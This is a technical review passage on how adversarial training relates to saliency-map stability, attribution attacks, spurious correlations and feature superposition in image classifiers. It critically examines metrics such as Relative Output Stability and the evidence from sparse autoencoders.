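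### A smoothing block for feature maps

The early layers of a convolutional network turn a picture into feature maps, which are grids of activations that record where each learned pattern occurs. The smoothing block passes a fixed Gaussian filter over every feature map, replacing each activation with a weighted average of itself and its eight neighbours. A learned 1×1 convolution then mixes the filtered maps, and the block adds the result to the original maps A:

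$$\mathrm{SmoothBlock}(A)=A+\mathrm{Conv}_{1\times1}\big(G_\sigma(A)\big)$$

Rapid variation between neighbouring activations can make the input gradient change abruptly, and the filter damps this variation. Adding the original maps back lets the network keep fine detail. Bhusal and colleagues usually placed the block after the network's first convolutional or residual block.

They measured the input-gradient maps of 1,000 test images that all three networks classified correctly. The Gini index measures how sparse a map is, from 0 when every pixel has the same score to nearly 1 when a single pixel has almost all of the total score. Relative Output Stability (ROS) compares the change in the map with the change in the network's output, and lower values are better.

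| Dataset | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Gini | ROS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Ordinary | 89.9% | 9.5% | 0.54 | 11.03 |
| | Adversarial | 79.9% | 67.7% | 0.74 | 13.12 |
| | Adversarial, smoothed | 80.3% | 66.8% | 0.73 | 11.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 90.9% | 4.8% | 0.49 | 2.33 |
| | Adversarial | 80.5% | 54.3% | 0.68 | 2.55 |
| | Adversarial, smoothed | 80.8% | 53.9% | 0.67 | 2.54 |
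| ImageNette | Ordinary | 96.3% | 1.6% | 0.51 | 2.74 |
| | Adversarial | 70.8% | 12.2% | 0.53 | 2.88 |
| | Adversarial, smoothed | 66.6% | 13.5% | 0.54 | 2.77 |

Adversarial training made the maps sparser but worsened ROS, where lower is better, on all three datasets. Smoothing kept the sparsity and reversed about two thirds of the increase in ROS on Fashion-MNIST, but almost none of it on CIFAR-10. On ImageNette, where the increase was small, smoothing reversed most of it but lowered clean accuracy by 4.2 points.

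The ROS figures have no error bars, but a test of other filters gives a rough idea of the noise. If the code follows the formula in the paper, the nine weights of the Gaussian filter are nearly equal, so it should behave almost exactly like the mean filter that Bhusal and colleagues also tried. Yet the mean filter scored 12.16 on Fashion-MNIST, 2.59 on CIFAR-10 and 2.52 on ImageNette. On CIFAR-10, the difference between the two filters' scores is larger than the whole recovery, and on ImageNette it is larger than the original damage. The CIFAR-10 recovery also depended on the position of the smoothing block. When it was placed after the second or third residual block, the score was slightly worse than with no smoothing.

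The ImageNette network is a poor test of robust training because attacks still reduce its accuracy from 70.8% to 12.2%, even though its perturbation budget in training was only 1/255. The CIFAR-10 training used a budget of 0.1, about three times the usual size. A robust accuracy of 54.3% would be surprisingly high for that budget, so the figure is more useful for comparing the three networks than as an absolute measure.

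### What Relative Output Stability measures

Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, introduced ROS to compare explanation methods, such as input gradients and LIME, on the same model. They argue that an explanation should change when the model's behaviour changes, so a measure of stability should take that behaviour into account. The appendix of Bhusal and colleagues defines the score as

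$$\mathrm{ROS}(x)=\max_{x'}\frac{\big\|\big(\phi(x)-\phi(x')\big)/\phi(x)\big\|}{\max\big(\|z(x)-z(x')\|,\;\epsilon_{\min}\big)}$$

Here φ is the saliency map, z is the network's list of class scores, and x′ is a slightly altered picture with the same predicted label. The division in the numerator is pixel by pixel, and the small constant ε_min prevents division by zero.

A given change to an image moves one model's output by the same amount whichever explanation method is being tested, but it can move different models' outputs by different amounts. Halving all of a network's class scores leaves its predictions and the relative importance of its pixels unchanged, but doubles its ROS as long as the output changes stay above ε_min. Adversarial training makes outputs less sensitive to small input changes, so it can worsen ROS even if the explanation maps are as stable as before.

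A smaller change in the outputs could account for the entire reported conflict. On CIFAR-10, ROS would rise from 2.33 to 2.55 if the maps changed as much as before and the outputs changed 9% less. The corresponding reductions in output change are 16% on Fashion-MNIST and 5% on ImageNette. If adversarial training halved the change in the outputs on CIFAR-10, the reported scores would imply that the maps changed about 45% less than before.

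These calculations assume that the published scores are on an ordinary scale. Agarwal and colleagues plot logarithms, and Bhusal and colleagues do not say which scale they use. If the scores are natural logarithms, the outputs would have to move 20% less on CIFAR-10, 13% less on ImageNette and 88% less on Fashion-MNIST. The Fashion-MNIST figure is much harder to attribute to the outputs alone.

The numerator also penalizes sparse maps. If a two-pixel map changes from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.6, 0.4), each score changes by 20% and the numerator is 0.28. A sparser map that changes from (0.99, 0.01) to (0.98, 0.02) moves only a tenth as far, but its second score doubles, so the numerator is 1.00. The rise in sparsity may therefore also have caused some of the rise in ROS, but probably not all of it, because smoothing lowered ROS on Fashion-MNIST while barely changing the Gini index.

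Bhusal and colleagues also compared the map of each picture with the map of a noisy copy, using a measure of structural similarity that ignores how much the output changed. By this measure, adversarial training made the maps more stable on all three datasets, and smoothing made them even more stable. The conflict therefore appears only when the score is calculated by dividing by the change in output. Reporting the numerator and denominator of ROS separately would show which of them adversarial training changed.

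Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, criticise measures that largely ignore differences in the model's outputs, because they can reveal a weakness of the network instead of the explanation method. This is a good objection for comparisons of explanation methods, but a comparison of training procedures should reveal the network's weaknesses.

The sparser maps were generally no less faithful. To measure faithfulness, Bhusal and colleagues removed the highest-scoring pixels, filled the gaps with estimates, and recorded how far the network's output dropped. For Integrated Gradients maps, adversarial training raised the score from 0.42 to 0.49 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.33 to 0.40 on ImageNette. On Fashion-MNIST the score fell from 0.32 to 0.31, and smoothing lowered it to 0.28.

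### How people rated the maps

Bhusal and colleagues showed input-gradient maps for 20 images from Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 to 65 graduate students with at least a year's experience in computer vision. The students did not know which network had produced each map. They rated each map from 1 to 5 on whether it gave enough information to understand the decision and whether it made them trust the classification. They also chose the most comprehensible of three maps shown side by side.

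| | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough information | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| Trust | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |
| Share of participants who preferred it | 15% | 27% | 58% |

Adversarial training accounts for most of the improvement in both ratings. Participants often described its maps as sharp but incomplete, and smoothing seems to have restored some of the missing structure. The study doesn't test stability, because participants never saw how a map changed when the picture changed slightly. It also doesn't show that the maps helped people judge the network, since the researchers did not ask participants to predict its mistakes.

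### Attacks that change only the map

An attacker can aim at the explanation and leave the prediction alone. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, wrote this attack as

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} D\big(I(x),\,I(x+\delta)\big)\quad\text{with the same predicted label for } x \text{ and } x+\delta$$

The attack changes a picture in repeated small steps that increase the difference between its saliency map and the original map. It then keeps the altered picture whose map differs most, among those the network still gives the same label. One version lowers the scores of the most important pixels, another moves the map's centre as far as possible, and a third increases the importance of a region the attacker chooses. In one example, the map for a picture of a trailer truck shifted to a cloud above the truck, while the network still labelled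 the picture correctly.

Ghorbani and colleagues attacked the explanations for 512 correctly classified ImageNet photographs, changing each pixel by at most 8 on the 0–255 scale. Even random noise within this limit reduced the average overlap between the 1,000 most important pixels before and after the change to less than 30%. Deliberate attacks were far more effective. Integrated Gradients was more robust to them than the other methods, but still vulnerable.

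Protecting a model's prediction from attack does not necessarily protect its saliency map. A small input change δ alters the output by an amount that depends on the gradient, and it alters the gradient itself by about Hδ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives. In a one-layer model, the same l-infinity attack does the most damage to both the prediction and the map. In a deeper network, Ghorbani and colleagues found that the most damaging directions for the two were nearly at right angles for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also nearly at right angles, so the result shows only that the two weaknesses are largely separate, not that protecting one harms the other.

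They also point out that the saliency method works correctly in these attacks. It computes the gradient accurately for both pictures, and the gradient has changed. At least part of the remedy must therefore be in how developers train the network.

A dishonest developer can build a model that discriminates but whose explanations look harmless. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes work by Slack and colleagues on such a model. The model discriminates on real data but behaves differently on the unnatural, altered inputs that LIME and SHAP use to explain it. Its explanations could be perfectly stable and still not reflect how it treats real data.

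### Training for stable maps

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Attribution Regularization*, built a defence into the training loss:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L(\theta,x,y)+\lambda\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon}s\big(\mathrm{IG}(x,x')\big)\Big]$$

IG(x, x′) uses Integrated Gradients to assign each pixel a share of the change in loss between the original picture and the altered one, and s measures the overall size of these shares. The shares always add up to the total change in loss, so if s is their sum and λ is 1, the objective is exactly that of adversarial training.

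Chen and colleagues penalize the absolute values of pixels' effects on the loss because large changes can cancel out in a plain sum. If one pixel raises the loss by 5 and another lowers it by 5, the sum is 0, but the sum of absolute values is 10. In their best version, the attacker looks for an image with both a high loss and a large attribution penalty, so the network trains against both at once. *Enhanced Regularizers for Attributional Robustness* (2020) likewise treats stable attributions as an extension of robust prediction.

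The table gives results for ordinary training, adversarial training and this combined version, in that order. The last column gives the share of the most important pixels that stayed the same after an attack on the map.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) | Important pixels kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.2 / 98.4 / 98.3 | 0.0 / 92.5 / 88.2 | 46.6 / 62.6 / 72.5 |
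| Fashion-MNIST | 90.9 / 85.7 / 85.4 | 0.0 / 73.0 / 70.3 | 39.0 / 46.1 / 72.1 |
| Traffic signs | 98.6 / 97.6 / 95.7 | 21.1 / 83.2 / 77.1 | 54.2 / 68.9 / 74.0 |
| Flowers | 86.8 / 83.8 / 82.4 | 0.0 / 41.9 / 47.1 | 8.1 / 55.9 / 66.3 |

Adversarial training alone made the maps harder to attack on every dataset, including Fashion-MNIST, where Bhusal and colleagues reported their largest loss of output stability. This contrast fits the suspicion that ROS makes the conflict look larger than it is, although the two experiments used different attacks and explanation methods.

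Adding the attribution penalty improved the maps further and lowered clean accuracy by at most two percentage points compared with adversarial training. Robust accuracy fell by about three to six points on three datasets and rose by five on the flower dataset. The flower percentages are all consistent with a test set of 136 images, in which case the rise would amount to only seven more images classified correctly under attack.

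A simpler version penalizes the attribution but doesn't otherwise train on the attacked loss. On the flower images, it kept 64.7% of the important pixels, more than adversarial training did, but its robust accuracy was only 24.3%. A network's attribution maps can therefore be comparatively stable even when its predictions are easy to attack.

The drop in robust accuracy may be avoidable. When training ended, the attribution penalty was still much larger than the ordinary loss. For the simpler version on handwritten digits, the ordinary loss was about 1 and the penalty was between 10 and 20. Chen and colleagues suspect numerical problems with the second derivatives the method needs, or an unsuitable network design. A better optimiser might improve both results.

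### Stable maps from ordinary training

Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, compared several ways of stabilising maps. They measured sensitivity as

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\left\|\frac{\phi(x)}{\|\phi(x)\|}-\frac{\phi(x+\delta)}{\|\phi(x+\delta)\|}\right\|-\gamma\,\|l(x)-l(x+\delta)\|$$

where l is the list of log-probabilities and γ a weight. Scaling both maps to length 1 means that only the relative importance of the pixels matters. The measure subtracts the change in output instead of dividing by it, so a network with very steady outputs cannot get an enormous score from a small denominator. The table shows their results for a ResNet50 trained on ImageNette.

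| Training | Clean accuracy | Sensitivity of the map |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77% | 0.61 |
| Adversarial | 78% | 0.21 |
| Penalty on input gradients | 84% | 0.11 |
| Ordinary, with a high learning rate | 83% | 0.10 |
| Ordinary, with smoother neurons swapped in afterwards | 10% | 0.00 |

Adversarial training reduced sensitivity by about two thirds without a loss of clean accuracy, although the spread around both averages was wide. The subtraction could only have made adversarial training look worse, because less is subtracted when a network's outputs move less. On the same dataset, Bhusal and colleagues had found slightly worse stability with adversarial training, as measured by ROS.

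The high learning rate did even better without extra computation. Training with large steps tends to end in regions where the loss changes gently as the parameters change, and Mehrpanah and colleagues prove, under idealised assumptions, that this also limits how quickly the input gradient changes. Their main comparison does not report accuracy under attack, so it does not show whether the high learning rate also protects predictions. The maps in the last row were perfectly stable only because the classifier had been reduced to guessing among ten classes, so judging explanations alone can be misleading.

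The remedy did not work for every kind of explanation. In vision transformers, attention weights determine how much each patch of a picture draws on the others, and some explanations use these weights as a map. Higher learning rates concentrated the attention on fewer patches but made those maps easier to change, so sparsity and stability did conflict for this kind of map.

### Explanations and changed backgrounds

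None of these stability measures tests whether a network stays accurate when backgrounds change. Chen and colleagues suggest that training for stable attributions might reduce reliance on spurious features, because such features should not receive reliable attributions. The shared model in the two-feature example is a counterexample, because its attribution map is perfectly stable even though it relies on a spurious feature.

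The "right for the right reasons" penalty of Ross and colleagues addresses the problem directly. In the comparison by Friedrich and colleagues, it greatly improved accuracy on the clothing pictures with decoy squares, but this result covers only one correlation shift, in which the cue was known and marked.

The penalty only makes the output insensitive to small changes in the marked pixels. Replacing a lake with a forest is a large change, so a network can have almost no gradient with respect to the water pixels in any training picture and still change its prediction when the water disappears. Testing with swapped backgrounds is therefore necessary even when the saliency map looks right.

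*Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations* uses explanations as training data instead. A counterfactual explanation is a small change to a picture that would make the classifier choose a different label. To produce one for a target label ỹ, the method looks for an altered picture x′ that minimises

$$\|x'-x\|_2^2+\gamma L(x',\tilde y)-\tau\hat q(x',\tilde y)+\beta\|x'-x\|_0$$

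The terms favour a small change, classification as the target label, a picture that resembles others of the target class, and few altered pixels. The term q̂ estimates how plausible the picture is for that class. As with the adversarial changes described earlier, the researchers trained a new network on the altered pictures and their target labels and tested it on unaltered pictures. They chose the target labels at random, so only the alterations could be used to predict them.

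| Training pictures | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.6% | 65.0% |
| Altered by an l2 attack | 86.1% | 56.6% |
| Altered by an l-infinity attack | 86.0% | 61.7% |
| l2 counterfactuals without the plausibility term | 88.6% | 63.0% |
| Plausible counterfactuals | 86.5% | 76.1% |

Plausible counterfactuals raised worst-group accuracy by 11 points over standard training (the paper's text gives 12) and lowered average accuracy by 1 point. The method needs no group labels, unlike group DRO, which reached 84.6% in a different training setup.

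The cause of the gain is uncertain. The successful method made the alterations plausible and limited the number of altered pixels, while the other methods did neither. Training without each of these two terms in turn would show which one matters. It is not obvious why the plausibility term alone would favour birds over backgrounds, since a typical training picture of a water bird also contains water. The paper claims an advantage over standard training only for Waterbirds, not for its second dataset, in which dogs appear indoors or outdoors.

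### Tests under strong attack

A strong test of robust accuracy uses several attacks, including some that do not follow gradients, because gradient masking can make a single gradient attack fail. The experiments in this section do not meet this standard. Bhusal and colleagues used only projected gradient descent, the repeated small-step attack common in adversarial training. Chen and colleagues report one robust accuracy for each network. The counterfactual study includes no test under attack, so its 76.1% cannot show success on both kinds of robustness.

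The omission matters most for methods that shrink input gradients, because shrinking them can cause gradient masking. Bhusal and colleagues compute the attack's gradients through the smoothing block, which makes masking less likely, but a gradient-free attack would be a better check.

Some newer methods connect the goals more directly. *Explainability-Guided Defense* (2026) uses LIME to find irrelevant or unstable features, then suppresses them with masking, gradient penalties and targeted adversarial training. In their work on explanation-guided adversarial training, Chen and colleagues observe that earlier methods matched explanations to human annotations or kept them stable under attack, but seldom did both.

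For small changes, the penalty on marked pixels resembles adversarial training against an attacker who can alter only the background. If a person marks the water in a picture of a duck, the penalty discourages the network from reacting to slight changes in the water, but an attacker can still change the duck. Combining the penalty with adversarial training could therefore help.

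## What happens to features inside the network

A saliency map relates a network's output to the pixels of a picture. Some researchers think the link between adversarial robustness and interpretability lies in the layers of activations between the pixels and the output. In their work, a feature is a property of the input, such as the presence of a beak, that a layer represents as a direction in its activations. The more strongly the property is present, the further the activations move in that direction. In superposition, a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, so some of their directions must overlap.

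### Three features in two dimensions

Take a layer with two neurons and three features. The directions come from an example by Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, and the names are invented:

$$v_{\text{beak}}=(1,\,0),\qquad v_{\text{wheel}}=(0,\,1),\qquad v_{\text{petal}}=(0.71,\,0.71)$$

The overlap of two directions is their inner product. It is 0 for beak and wheel, and 0.71 for petal with either of the others. To find out how strongly feature j is present, the next layer takes the inner product of the activations h with that feature's direction:

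$$\langle v_j,h\rangle=a_j+\sum_{i\neq j}a_i\,\langle v_i,v_j\rangle$$

Here aᵢ is the true strength of feature i. The sum on the right is interference, the part of the reading that comes from other features.

In a picture of a duck, the beak has strength 1 and the wheel and petal have strength 0, but the petal reading is still 0.71. The network can ignore readings below 0.75 by using a negative bias followed by a ReLU. If an attacker raises the beak to 1.2 and the wheel to 0.2, the activations move to (1.2, 0.2) and the petal reading rises to 0.99, almost what a real petal would produce. With a third neuron and three perpendicular directions, the petal reading would have stayed at 0.

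The threshold works only if the features are sparse, meaning that most of them are absent from most pictures. A picture with both a beak and a wheel would give a petal reading of 1.41 even without an attack.

Real layers have hundreds of dimensions and much smaller overlaps between features, but an attacker can use many of these overlaps at once. Suppose one feature overlaps by 0.1 with each of 100 others. Changing each of the others by 0.1 adds 0.01 to the first feature's reading, for a total of 1. The overlaps make the largest possible change in the reading 11 times as big if the attacker's limit applies to each feature separately, as in an l-infinity attack, but only 1.41 times as big if it applies to the Euclidean length of the whole change.

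Neurons can be hard to interpret even when feature directions don't overlap. In the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that polysemantic neurons, which respond to several features, also arise when perpendicular directions are rotated away from the neurons. For example, if two features have the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), both neurons respond to both features, although the overlap is 0 and the features don't interfere.

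### Overlap as a cause of adversarial vulnerability

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, suggested that adversarial attacks exploit this interference. They studied small networks that compress a list of sparse features into fewer dimensions and reconstruct it. As superposition formed, vulnerability to attack more than tripled and closely tracked the number of features per dimension.

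If superposition also explains attacks on real networks, robustness and separable internal features are largely the same goal, since both require feature directions that do not overlap. A layer with no overlap cannot store more features than it has dimensions, so Elhage and colleagues predict that robust models will represent fewer features and perform worse. But they hesitate to say how far superposition accounts for adversarial examples in practice, because other theories explain them without it. For example, in the two-class problem of Tsipras and colleagues, a linear classifier that adds up thousands of weak features is easy to attack, although every feature has its own input dimension.

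Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the hypothesis in both directions, using networks that compress 100 features into 20 dimensions:

$$\hat x=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W^{T}Wx+b\big)$$

Each column of W is the direction of one feature. The column for a fully stored feature has length about 1, so the sum of the squared weights divided by 20 approximates the number of features per dimension.

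Gorton and Lewis varied superposition by training 30 networks on data of different sparsity. Vulnerability to l2 attacks rose with superposition, except for a dip where the features settled into pairs pointing in opposite directions. They also trained new networks on an equal mixture of clean and attacked inputs to vary robustness. At a given sparsity, these networks had less superposition than the ordinary ones. In the pair they examined closely, the average overlap in the network trained on the mixture was about half that in the ordinary network.

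Both interventions also change something else. Sparser data differ from denser data before any network is trained on them, though Gorton and Lewis argue that this should hide the effect, not create it. The measure used for the robust networks is more awkward because it falls when directions get shorter, even if the features and the angles between them stay the same. For example, if a hundred directions of length 1 give 5 features per dimension, shrinking them all to 0.9 lowers the figure to 4.05. Adversarial training penalises large weights in linear models, so some shrinkage is likely here too. The robust networks were also often more robust than their level of superposition would predict, so the amount of superposition cannot be the whole explanation.

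Stevinson and colleagues built a task in which they could recompute the right answer after every attack. Each input holds evidence for k classes, the label is the class with the most evidence, and a linear network must pass everything through m dimensions. An attack counts as successful only if the prediction changes and the true answer does not. When m equalled k, the network gave every class a perpendicular direction and 1,000 attempts produced no successful attack. Accuracy under attack fell as the classes outnumbered the dimensions:

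| Robust accuracy | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes per dimension | 3 classes per dimension | 4 classes per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network with 2 dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| Network with 5 dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

Adding classes probably makes the task harder in itself, because the winning class leads by less. Comparing networks with similar numbers of classes avoids most of this problem. Five classes in five dimensions gave 92.0%, whereas two dimensions gave 75.8% with four classes and 31.0% with six. But the network with more overlap is also narrower, so this comparison cannot separate the effects of superposition and width. The researchers came closer to separating them by forcing one class's direction to stay perpendicular to all the others. Attacks between the other classes then no longer affected that class's inputs.

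They also derive the best l2 attack for moving an input from class s to class t. If W_e is the matrix that maps the input to the m dimensions, and w_s and w_t are the directions from which the network reads the two classes, the attack is proportional to

$$W_e^{T}(w_t-w_s)$$

Attacks found by projected gradient descent had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with the directions this formula predicts, compared with 0 for random directions. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because in a linear network the formula is the gradient of the difference between two class scores. A gradient attack should therefore match it whether or not the feature directions overlap.

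The overlaps help explain why an attack on one network often works on another. Networks trained on independent inputs arranged their classes differently from run to run, and only 5% of attacks transferred between them. When the inputs were strongly correlated in a shared pattern, the networks arranged their classes in nearly the same way, and 98% of attacks transferred.

### Interference in image classifiers

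Nobody knows the full list of features in a trained image network, but the final layer has one known direction per class. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer of 2, 3, 5 or 10 dimensions just before the final one, and tested whether the overlaps between class directions predict an attack's side effects on other classes. One attack that turned a truck into a car, for example, also lowered the score for horse and raised the score for ship. For classes other than the original and the target, the correlation between predicted and actual side effects was 0.89 with two dimensions and 0.16 with ten. ResNet-50 networks showed a similar decline, from 0.80 to 0.33.

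The correlation may be high partly because the layer is so narrow. In two dimensions, a movement from truck towards car can take few directions, so it will tend to affect the remaining classes in similar ways. Comparing the overlaps with the transformers' accuracy reveals a more serious difficulty. The attack has an l-infinity limit of 2/255, and the corrupted images have changes such as noise, blur and weather effects.

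| Dimensions before the final layer | Average overlap between classes | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Accuracy on corrupted pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 57.6% | 11.5% | 50.2% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 78.2% | 12.9% | 66.5% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 87.5% | 13.4% | 74.8% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 89.1% | 13.8% | 77.2% |

The average overlap falls by four fifths from the top row to the bottom, but robust accuracy rises by only 2.3 points. As a share of clean accuracy, robust accuracy falls from 20% to 15%. Stevinson and colleagues take the small change in robust accuracy as a sign that vulnerability is not simply a lack of capacity. It equally suggests that overlap in the last layer affects the direction of an attack much more than whether the attack succeeds. The earlier layers may also have superposition, which this experiment did not control. The paper concludes that superposition is sufficient for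 adversarial vulnerability but not necessary.

Ordinary regularisation can produce the same pattern without a narrow layer. As the researchers raised weight decay from 0.1 to 2.0, the number of dimensions that carried 95% of the variation in the activations fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. The group DRO of Sagawa and colleagues needs a large penalty on the parameters, so using it in joint training might crowd features together while the network learns to perform better on its worst group. The weight-decay comparison does not include accuracy under attack, so it doesn't show whether the crowding does any harm.

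### Counting features with sparse autoencoders

To look for superposition in the inner layers, researchers first have to estimate the features. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small second network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations h as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary:

$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}h+b),\qquad \min\;\|h-W_{\text{dec}}z\|_2^2+\lambda\|z\|_1$$

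The columns of W_dec are the dictionary directions, and z lists how strongly each is active. The l1 penalty keeps most entries of z at zero. Another version keeps only the k largest entries.

Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on ResNet18 networks that had been trained on ImageNet, either normally or against l2 attacks with budgets of 1, 3 and 5. For the same number of active latents, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis infer that these networks have less superposition, and say they can think of no other change that would lower the reconstruction error.

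Reconstruction error may also fall because the network discards information and its activations then vary along fewer dimensions. Such activations are easier to reconstruct even if the remaining features overlap as much as before. The fall in error is therefore good evidence that adversarial training simplifies the activations, but weaker evidence that it separates the features. Nobody has a way to run the reverse test, which would set the amount of superposition in a real network and measure the effect on robustness.

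In the last stage of the network, clean pictures activated 126 dictionary features on average, while pictures altered by projected gradient descent activated 351. An increase would be expected if attacks add up many small interferences. But pictures altered by a single-step attack activated only 128, and the comparison did not include pictures with random noise, so some of the increase may have occurred because the attacked activations were unfamiliar to the autoencoder.

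Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, use sparse autoencoders to count features instead. They add up each dictionary feature's activity over many inputs, divide by the total to get a share pᵢ, and compute the number of effective features F from the entropy of the shares:

$$F=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\log p_i\Big),\qquad \psi=\frac{F}{N}$$

N is the number of neurons in the layer. Four equally active features give F = 4. If one has 97% of the activity and the others 1% each, F is about 1.18. A ψ above 1 means the layer has more effective features than neurons, which is how Bereska and colleagues define superposition. On 100 toy networks in which the overlaps were visible in the weights, the autoencoder version of the measure correlated at 0.94 with the version computed from the weights.

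They then trained networks against attacks on handwritten digits, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, varying the number of classes and the width of the network. The hypothesis predicts fewer features everywhere. The result depended on how demanding the task was for the network:

- On two-class problems, adversarial training increased the number of effective features, up to double.
- On ten-class problems, it reduced the number by up to 60%.
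- One-layer networks with 8 hidden units lost features on every task, while those with 512 gained them even with ten classes.
- In a full-width ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half of their features and the late layers gained up to four times as many. At a quarter of the width, the late gain disappeared.

According to Bereska and colleagues, a network can become robust by adding features when it has abundant capacity, but has to cut features when capacity is scarce. This fits the finding of Mądry and colleagues that robust networks need more capacity. It also offers an explanation for trade-offs, because a small network that uses dimensions to withstand attacks has fewer left for everything else. The severity of the trade-offs would then depend on the network's size, which makes larger networks an obvious remedy to try.

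The regimes summarize trends that have many exceptions. In some three-class tasks, weak attacks in training increased the number of features and stronger ones reduced it, and two-class networks sometimes had fewer features than three-class ones. Bereska and colleagues have no explanation for either result. They also advise against reading F as a literal count, because it depends on the dictionary size and the l1 penalty. If the penalty is too weak, the autoencoder keeps splitting features into finer ones as its dictionary grows.

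Their results contradict the claim that networks always become robust by representing less, but they do not refute the superposition hypothesis as directly as they seem to. If a layer of 100 neurons goes from 20 effective features to 40, ψ rises only from 0.2 to 0.4, and no feature has to overlap with any other. The main comparisons give the number of features relative to an ordinarily trained network, which does not show whether the expanding layers were in superposition at all.

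### Which features disappear

Neither the autoencoder's error nor the entropy measure identifies which features a network drops. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) investigates this in the toy networks of Gorton and Lewis, counting a feature as dropped if its direction is shorter than 0.01. At all four sparsity levels tested, the adversarially trained network dropped more features than the ordinary one. Slightly shrinking every direction would not produce this result, so the result answers part of the objection to the earlier measure. But Elimadi chose the four levels from the range in which the effect appears.

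He then labelled 30 of the 100 features robust in advance and multiplied them by 6.0, and labelled the other 70 non-robust and multiplied them by 0.2. Adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 non-robust features at every sparsity level. At the two highest levels the ordinary network dropped none, so the attacks must have caused the adversarially trained network to drop the 70.

The exact match is less surprising given the sizes involved. The attacker's budget was 10% of the average length of an input, or roughly 1 on these data, while a weak feature never exceeds 0.2, so the attacker can change any weak feature by several times its size. Losing a weak feature also adds only about 1/900 as much to the squared error as losing a strong one. The experiment therefore shows only that adversarial training discards features with a small signal, not that it discards misleading features in general.

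### Less overlap, fewer features and readable features

The studies are easy to read as measuring one quantity, but they measure several, and each can change for reasons of its own.

| Study | Measurement | What else could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Gorton and Lewis, toy networks | Squared weights per dimension | Shorter directions |
| Gorton and Lewis, ResNet18 | Error of a sparse autoencoder | Activations that vary along fewer dimensions |
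| Stevinson and colleagues, transformers | Overlap between class directions | Covers only the last layer |
| Bereska and colleagues | Effective features, from the entropy of their activity | More even use of the same features |
| Elimadi | Directions longer than 0.01 | Choice of sparsity levels |

Less superposition means less overlap between features relative to the number of dimensions available. A network can achieve this by dropping features or by spreading all of them over more dimensions. This may explain the difference between the ResNet results. ImageNet's 1,000 classes put a ResNet18 under much more pressure than CIFAR-10's ten. The higher pressure would predict simpler activations on ImageNet, and the lower pressure would predict additional features on CIFAR-10. The difference could also come from the measures used, and applying both measures to the same networks would settle this.

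None of these studies tests whether the features are readable, which would require showing people what activates a feature and checking whether they can name it or predict when it will be active. Bereska and colleagues note that if robust networks were easier to interpret only because they represent less, their number of features should fall everywhere, and it does not. A good autoencoder score is no substitute for a test with people. Shi and colleagues cite a result in which autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. Perpendicular directions can also leave every neuron polysemantic, as in the rotated example, so someone who inspects neurons one by one may gain nothing from reduced overlap.

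### Features that a network may need when the data change

If a network short of capacity drops the features with the smallest signal, it could lose the ones it needs under distribution shift. In a photograph of a water bird, the water covers a large area and gives a strong signal, while the bill may take up a few dozen pixels. Elimadi's result suggests that adversarial training would discard the bill and keep the water, because it selects features by the size of their signal rather than their relation to the label. This agrees with the regression results of Moayeri and colleagues, in which scaling up a spurious feature increased reliance on it under l-infinity training.

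None of the studies in this section tests this directly. Elimadi's networks only reconstruct their input, so they have no labels and no distinction between core and spurious features. Stevinson and colleagues come closest by testing transformers on corrupted pictures. The transformers kept 85% to 87% of their clean accuracy at every width of the narrow layer, so overlap between classes made almost no difference for this kind of shift. But corruptions leave the object on its usual background, and the transformers had no adversarial training.

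Gorton and Lewis examined networks from the suite that Salman and colleagues released, which Moayeri and colleagues also used for their background tests. Training against l2 attacks made these networks' activations easier to decompose and increased their reliance on backgrounds. This is indirect evidence that simpler internal features can accompany worse behaviour when backgrounds change. Neither study checked which features the robust networks had lost, so it is unknown whether one causes the other.

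Superposition could also cause errors under distribution shift, even without an attacker. In the synthetic task of Stevinson and colleagues, features that often occurred together tended to be represented in directions that interfere little with each other. Features that rarely occur together in training can overlap with little harm there, like the beak and the petal in the small example. A test set with new combinations, such as water birds in forests, would bring those features together and produce false readings. In that case, reducing overlap would help with both kinds of robustness, provided the network keeps its core features.

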